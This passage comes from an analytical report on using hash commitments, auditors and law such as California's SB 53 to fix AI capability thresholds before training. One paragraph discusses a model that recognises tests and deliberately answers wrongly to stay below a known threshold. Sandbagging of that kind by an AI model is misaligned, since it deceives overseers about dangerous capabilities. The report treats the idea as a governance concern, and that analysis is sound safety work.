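This structure allows a new kind of selective reveal. The developer could write a biology threshold of 50% in clause 1 and one of 40% in clause 4, then open whichever suited the score. The register would show only one digest. An exception in a hidden clause could also cancel the threshold in a visible one.

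### The precedent of nuclear declarations

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, solved the problem of duplicate entries for declarations of nuclear sites. The United States wanted North Korea to declare all its nuclear sites at the start of disarmament talks. North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if the talks failed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed that North Korea commit to the complete declaration at once and open it site by site.

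The scheme lays a grid over the map, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart. This gives 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, each with exactly one place in a Merkle tree. For each point, North Korea would commit to a description of the site there or, if there was none, to an empty entry. Outsiders can't tell empty entries from descriptions of sites, so the tree also hides the number of sites, which was likely 100 to 200.

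Each entry has several levels. The outer level contains the facility's type, coordinates and status, and a hash of an inner level that lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material. North Korea could reveal that a storage site exists months before it revealed what was inside. The outer level also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number.

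If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, the United States would send the site's coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the entry for that location. Inspectors could later visit a site described in the entry, but if the entry was empty, they would need a special inspection to check that nothing was there. The cryptography can't prove that the declaration is complete, but North Korea would have a reason to declare everything because inspectors might catch an omission.

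An AI developer could copy this design with a published list of numbered positions: 1 for biology, 2 for chemistry, 3 for cybersecurity, and so on. Each position would hold either one complete rule, including its exceptions, or an empty entry. If a critic asked for the threshold on autonomous replication, the developer could prove that it had one or admit that it hadn't. A second biology threshold in position 4 would be useless, because the list would assign that position to something else.

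An auditor with access to the developer's test results would be the counterpart of a site inspection. The auditor is needed because a developer could reveal its biology entry, where the model stayed below the threshold, but withhold its cybersecurity entry, where the model reached it, on security grounds. The auditor would read every withheld entry and publish a verdict on each without giving the number.

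Using a lottery to choose which withheld entries to open could reduce the reliance on the auditor. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could show some of its missile silos to be empty, with a public random number generator helping to decide which ones satellites inspect. If a developer withheld ten entries, three of which contained bad results, opening three at random would expose at least one bad result 71% of the time. The developer would have to accept in advance that the lottery might select an entry it had good reason to keep secret.

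### What a zero-knowledge proof could add

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that a country could show it was within a treaty's limits without revealing its warhead data. An AI developer could use the same tools to prove that its reported score was below a hidden threshold. It could also prove, without opening its other registered commitments, that none of them was for the same run.

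These proofs work only on data in a fixed format. The threshold would have to be a number in a known position, since a proof can't establish whether a model gave "significant help". The score would also need separate evidence. A proof about all the commitments in the register can't cover one the developer made elsewhere, so the rule that only registered commitments count is still necessary.

### Hiding that a run is coming

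Competitors who see a register entry for run 7 can tell that the developer is about to start a training run, even though they can't read the threshold. Over a few years, they could also learn how often the developer trains and how long its runs take. Some developers will decide that proving a threshold was fixed before a run isn't worth revealing this information.

A developer could hide the timing of its commitments by publishing one digest every Monday, whether or not it had anything to commit to, and keeping the run number inside the hashed text. In most weeks the text would be only "no commitment this week". With a secret salt in the hashed text, nobody outside could tell the dummy digests from the real ones.

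But dummies can also hide the trick with eight thresholds. The developer could commit to one of its eight rules on each of eight Mondays, reveal the 50% rule in August and claim that the other digests were dummies. Neither competitors nor the people checking for selective reveal can tell how many of the digests are real commitments.

The simplest solution is to open every dummy too, perhaps a year later. Readers could then confirm that only one rule named the run, though by then the model might have been on sale for months. Some of the digests might also contain rules for runs that hadn't started yet, which the developer would still want to hide. An auditor could read all the texts in August and confirm that only one rule applied to this run, or the developer could publish a zero-knowledge proof of it. The public could check the proof itself but would have to trust the auditor.

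Another solution is the late seed described earlier, which the developer computes from its commitment c and a later public random value. Because the seed depends on c, the developer has to pick one of its digests before training starts and the score is known. If it used the 40% digest in April and revealed the 50% one in August, the revealed digest would give a different seed. An auditor who regenerated the starting weights from that seed would find they didn't match the checkpoint from April. The other digests could then stay sealed, because none of them could belong to this run.

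This depends on the auditor repeating enough of the training to be sure that the run used the seed. In reinforcement learning, the starting weights are the same whichever digest the developer picks, so the auditor would have to check the task order and the model's random choices instead. A developer could still complete eight runs, each with its own digest, and release whichever model came in below its threshold. Selective reveal would then require seven extra training runs instead of seven extra hashes.

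## How a hash compares with publication, audit and filing with a regulator

The hypothetical developer could have avoided nearly all of these complications by posting its decision rule on its website in March. Readers would have saved copies, so they would have noticed if the developer had changed 50% to 55% in August. The developer would not have had to keep a salt safe or reveal the rule on time. Virologists could also have told it in April that 50% was too high.

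A hash adds something only if the developer has a good reason to hide the text for a while and the people it wants to convince don't fully trust anyone who has read it. A developer with no reason for secrecy can publish the text. If a developer does need secrecy but its critics all trust the same auditor, it can show her the text and let her vouch for the date.

| Method | Who can check the date | Who can judge the threshold before the run | What stays secret | What happens if the developer breaks the rule |
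|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone with an archived copy | Anyone | Nothing | Public criticism, and a penalty if a law makes the document binding |
| Salted hash | Anyone, from the timestamp | Nobody outside the company | The whole text, until the reveal | Outsiders see the breach after the reveal, but no penalty follows by itself |
| Deposit with an auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Whatever she doesn't publish | Whatever the contract provides |
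| Filing with a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, if it has the expertise | Whatever it doesn't release | Whatever the law provides |

Of these methods, only a hash lets the public verify the date of a text that was secret at the time. It is also the only one that gives nobody outside the company a chance to object to the threshold before the run.

The developer can combine these methods for a single rule by publishing most of the text, hashing the parts that need to stay secret, and giving an auditor the complete version on the same day. The choice for each part depends on who would gain from reading it early and whether that would do more harm than good.

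### What secrecy protects

Developers often justify secrecy by the risk of misuse, and they are right about some parts of a decision rule. An attacker might learn something from the 200 questions about hazardous laboratory work or from a detailed description of the safeguards, but he would learn almost nothing from "50% on version 2.1 of the test". The developer can publish that threshold and use hash commitments only for the questions and the safeguard tests. A threshold is sensitive mainly when it names a specific skill, because that may reveal which step experts think is holding attackers back.

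Competitors would learn more from publication than from a hash. They could see from the threshold roughly when the developer might have to stop. A good rule should also include the developer's forecast, which would let them see how capable the developer expects its next model to be. This is a reasonable argument for hashing the forecast, but a weaker one for hashing the threshold, because a rival that knows about a strict threshold may feel pressure to match it.

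Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described how that pressure can work. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in. But if the effect is real, a developer loses it while its threshold is secret, because recruits cannot cite a threshold they have not seen.

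Secrecy might also stop people from tuning a model to stay just below the threshold. A hash does little to prevent this, because the developer's own staff are best placed to tune the model, and they wrote the rule. An outside laboratory would have to withhold the test questions from the staff to stop them.

A hash could, however, hide the threshold from the model, whereas a published rule may end up in its training data. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that had read that a score of 50% triggers extra safeguards could, in principle, get a few questions wrong on purpose to stay below it.

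Keeping the text sealed until August would keep the number out of the training data for this run, but not for the next one. The developer could instead filter its own rule out of the data, but it would also have to remove every news story and forum post that repeated the figure. Keeping the number out of the data offers little protection, because a model capable of deliberately scoring low could guess that a low score on a weapons test is safer than a high one without knowing the threshold.

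### A lax threshold that nobody can challenge

The main objection to hashing is that a developer can hash a bad threshold. Suppose the developer chooses 50%, but most virologists would choose 40%. If the developer publishes the threshold in March, the virologists can object in April, when nobody knows the final score and the developer can still easily change the rule. If the developer publishes only a digest, the virologists first see the threshold in August, together with a score of 47%, which is below the developer's threshold but above theirs.

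By then the model may be on sale. The virologists' objection will also be less persuasive than it would have been in April, because the developer can reply that they chose 40% only after seeing 47%. They can't credibly make the same charge against the developer, because the hash proves that it set its threshold before the training run.

The developer can reduce this problem by publishing a ceiling on its threshold. In March it states that the threshold is no higher than 60%, names the test, and hashes the exact figure. Virologists can then argue in April that even 60% would be far too high. If the developer later reveals a threshold of 70%, everyone can see that it lied. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the ceiling immediately, but a plain statement takes almost no effort, and the reveal will show whether it was true.

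The developer can also reveal the rule before it has the score, because the digest already proves that the threshold predates the run. It could finish training on 31 July, publish the rule on 1 August, take objections for two weeks, and run the test on 15 August. Virologists who asked for 40% during those two weeks would not know the result, so nobody could accuse them of choosing a number to suit it. The developer might still have a good idea of the result from interim checkpoints. It would also have paid for the whole run by then, which makes it less likely than in March to accept a lower threshold.

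Outside experts can also protect themselves from the charge that the score influenced them. If they know which test the developer will use, they can publish their own threshold in March and compare it with the developer's in August.

A hash commitment does not help with harm that happens before the reveal. A model can be dangerous during training or internal use. If the sealed rule also determines when to pause the run, outsiders will not learn that the threshold was too high until after the run has ended. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for thresholds that apply during training, while a temporary seal is easier to justify for those that apply only at release.

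### Leaving the text with an auditor

An auditor who reads the rule in March can object to a lax threshold while there is time to change it, without telling competitors what it is. She can also confirm the date. But the public has to trust her about both the threshold and the date, and the developer usually pays her.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a set of rules for this kind of confidential review. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort the evidence behind safety claims into three levels of disclosure:

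- With public disclosure, the researchers release enough for anyone to repeat the evaluation.
- With controlled disclosure, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material. The public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and a statement of what the reviewers examined.
- With restricted disclosure, nobody outside sees the material. The researchers may mention the claim as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

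These levels are meant for academic papers, but the reasoning also applies to a sealed threshold. Nobody outside the developer examines the rule from March to August, so an unopened commitment deserves no more credit than a restricted claim. If the developer announced in June that it had a strict threshold and cited the digest as evidence, readers should ignore the word "strict". If an auditor had read the text, the developer could claim somewhat more, and after a full reveal it could claim as much as the published evidence supports.

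Vishwarupe and colleagues also observe that developers almost never publish the reasons for the threshold when they summarise an outside team's attempts to find dangerous abilities. A developer that hashes only "50%" would repeat this omission. The sealed text should include the reasons for choosing 50%, so that readers can judge them when the developer reveals the text.

One assurance firm questioned whether a hash is needed when a professional is involved. It told Öztürk, who created the PRML format, that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. In the appeal on Manifund, Öztürk calls this the strongest objection so far and accepts that the need for another layer of verification may be narrower than expected.

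The firm is right if everyone who relies on its assessment also trusts the firm. A bank that hires it to test a chatbot can read the plan, sign it and keep a dated copy, so the bank would gain very little from a digest. Frontier safety thresholds are different because the people who bear the risk are not the firm's clients and never see the plan. A digest would take a few seconds to add and would also protect the firm. If a critic later accused the firm of changing the criteria to please a client, it could prove that it hadn't.

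The firm's plan also fixes the criteria before testing rather than before training, and interim checkpoints may already have indicated the likely score by the time testing starts. An auditor's record can replace a commitment made in March only if the auditor received the text in March.

Auditors also depend on the developer for access. Amodei's essay supports embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Thezvi welcomes the promise but thinks it has not been fully kept in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Reading a decision rule requires far less access, so a developer that finds it hard to open its systems to outsiders can still give one of them a five-page document.

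### What the law requires

A regulator could both see the threshold early and penalize a developer for ignoring it. Current law provides for less of this than its critics and supporters might assume.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties on thresholds apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million:

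| Subject | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Publishing | Post a framework describing, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with it |
| Revising | Review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Redacting | Remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws, and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow |
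| Retaining | Keep the unredacted information for five years |
| Reporting results | Publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results no later than it releases a new model |
| Reporting on internal use | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments, normally every three months |

None of these duties depends on when a training run starts. The law also requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" defining thresholds, which seems to let it describe the method without giving the number. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, more specific amendments to an earlier version would have required developers to include capability thresholds in both their safety protocols and their transparency reports, and to disclose when a model exceeded one.

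The 30-day rule also leaves a gap. Suppose the invented developer has published its 50% threshold and its model scores 52% on 10 August. On 11 August it raises the threshold to 55%, and on 12 August it releases the model with a report that places it below the threshold. As the statute reads, the developer has until 10 September to publish the change and justify it. If it waited until then, the model would have been on sale for four weeks before readers learned that the threshold had moved.

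The law does make some lies riskier. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless it did so reasonably and in good faith. A developer that falsely announced in August that it had been following a threshold set in March could well break this rule. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may report violations to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. An engineer on the safety team who had an email proving that her colleagues chose the threshold in August could therefore send it to either authority.

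The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Delaying a frontier model by a month would cost far more, but a lawsuit would also embarrass the company and might reveal internal documents.

California nearly adopted a rule much closer to a commitment before training. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a written safety protocol before they began the initial training of a covered model. Developers would have had to keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward, and give the attorney general access to it.

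Under that bill, the attorney general could have asked for the March text and the complete list of changes. But the developer would have kept the records itself, so a dishonest one could have backdated them. A published digest for each version would have prevented this without making any of the text public.

SB 53 also originally required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

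### A digest beside each redaction

SB 53's redaction rules are the most natural place for a hash in current law. A developer that withholds its threshold as a trade secret has to keep the original for five years, but the public can't verify that the text it produces in 2031 is the one it withheld in 2026. If the developer printed a salted digest beside each redaction, anyone could check this once the threshold no longer needed to be secret. The law doesn't require such a digest, but its redaction rules don't forbid one.

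The developer should hash each withheld passage separately, because the digest of a complete document won't match a redacted copy. For example, *Credit Without Ground Truth*, a machine-learning paper from August 2026, comes with hashed analysis plans and a rule that amendments may only be added, never overwritten. But its experimenters had to remove their names for anonymous peer review, so the edited files no longer match the original digests. They supply a second list of digests for the edited copies and a note of what they removed. Until they release the originals, a reader can confirm that she has the right edited copy, but not that only the names were removed.

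The evidence also has to remain verifiable until the secret is revealed. A timestamp from 2026 is of little use in 2031 if the authority has closed and nobody can check its signature. In the appeal, Öztürk lists long-term verification as unfinished work for PRML and asks for $3,000 to ensure that a receipt issued in 2026 can still be verified offline in 2036, after services and signing keys have changed.

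### Europe and the proposals for new laws

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional. Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the safety and security part is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Those that sign commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework for managing systemic risks.

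The Commission has stronger enforcement powers than California. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. A company that fixed its threshold by hash could answer a request for information with evidence that the Commission could verify for itself.

Signatories also accept, in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), that managing systemic risk will often require at least the state of the art. If recording decision rules in advance became the accepted way to evaluate a model, the Commission could argue that signatories should do it too, without any amendment to the Code.

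Amodei's essay, a follow-up to his September call to "pace the frontier", proposes five elements for future AI legislation. The first is mandatory risk assessments. He wants independent auditors to check them and any federal law to be a floor that states can exceed. If such a law required an assessment before each training run, the developer could state its thresholds in an official document with a deadline. It could file the full text with the regulator and publish a hash of whatever the public version left out.

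Thezvi supports audited assessments but doubts they would restrain an uncooperative company. He asks who would choose the auditors and decide whether a report was good enough, and he doesn't see how to write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that even Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and he reads the framework as written for the law and the policy as "for real".

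A company may have sound legal reasons to keep two documents, but if their thresholds differ, a commitment to either one proves little unless the company has also stated which takes priority. The hypothetical developer could file a 60% threshold with the state, hash a 50% threshold for its own policy, and cite whichever was more convenient. Its March announcement should name every document that contains a threshold for the run and promise to follow the strictest.

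### Calls for preregistered evaluation

Several groups have recently asked AI evaluators to fix their criteria before seeing results. Öztürk lists three on Manifund. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations that compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. A 48-author paper on auditing frontier AI recommends preregistering evaluation protocols. PREP-Eval, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, calls for a timestamped preregistration.

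In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed request for preregistration. They reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, extracted 730 recommendations and organised them into a checklist. They ask for two preregistrations, one before anyone builds the test and another before anyone runs it. The second should include thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations. Evaluators should also record the score they expect.

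The checklist mentions hashes of non-public preregistrations as a way to support transparency when evaluators can't release everything. Reuel and colleagues present their list as input to a later round of expert consultation, so no one has yet agreed to follow it as a standard.

These requests concern evaluations in general, and an evaluator could satisfy most of them by fixing a plan the day before the test. That is too late for a threshold that should be set before the training run.

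### How many evaluators do it

Öztürk measured how often evaluators disclose a decision rule. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox pairs companies that use AI with firms that test it. It asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. Öztürk read all 29 case studies from the sandbox's 2025 and 2026 rounds and could work out the decision rule in three, or about 10%.

Only one case study gave an explicit number, the four-fifths benchmark. Under this US rule of thumb for detecting bias in hiring, no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. A New York City law requires bias audits and their disclosure, and Öztürk at first wrote that it also required the 80% figure. This was corrected a week later to say that the figure comes from auditing practice.

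Öztürk has a commercial interest in finding a gap, and the count relies on one reader's judgement of whether a rule is "recoverable". But Öztürk published an entry for every document, so a sceptic can repeat the work in a day or two. The count covers only whether the rule is visible. Even in the three good cases, a reader can't necessarily tell whether the threshold came before the result.

Reuel and colleagues provide a much larger count from their database of public information about 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. The field for a link to a benchmark's preregistration is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

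This zero is good evidence that nobody records preregistrations where the database's software could find them, but weaker evidence that they don't exist. Reuel and colleagues fill most of the database automatically from two existing formats, and neither has a dedicated field for a preregistration link, so the software could have missed a benchmark's preregistration. The field for whether a benchmark is still maintained is also empty in every case, although people plainly still maintain some of them.

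Öztürk found that similar fields are missing from CycloneDX, a standard for listing the components of software. Its entry for a model's performance has no dedicated place for a threshold and no standard way to refer to an earlier commitment. In late August Öztürk proposed an addition that would let these lists point to a PRML receipt. Öztürk describes adoption of independently checkable preregistration as "close to zero".

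Hashed or locked plans are easier to find among researchers. Examples appear in the 2026 papers by Xun, Panossian, and Pham Van and Tran, and in Zhang's *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026). Zhang asked three leading models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. Zhang locked the plans in a form intended to make later changes visible, and released the prompts, answers and judges' verdicts. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of two worlds and none of 15 in the hardest.

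These examples show that a small team with little money can use the method, but they aren't a survey, so they don't show how quickly it is spreading. These researchers had less to lose than a frontier developer would. Xun could still publish the paper after its main prediction failed, whereas a developer whose model reaches its threshold may have to hold back a product.
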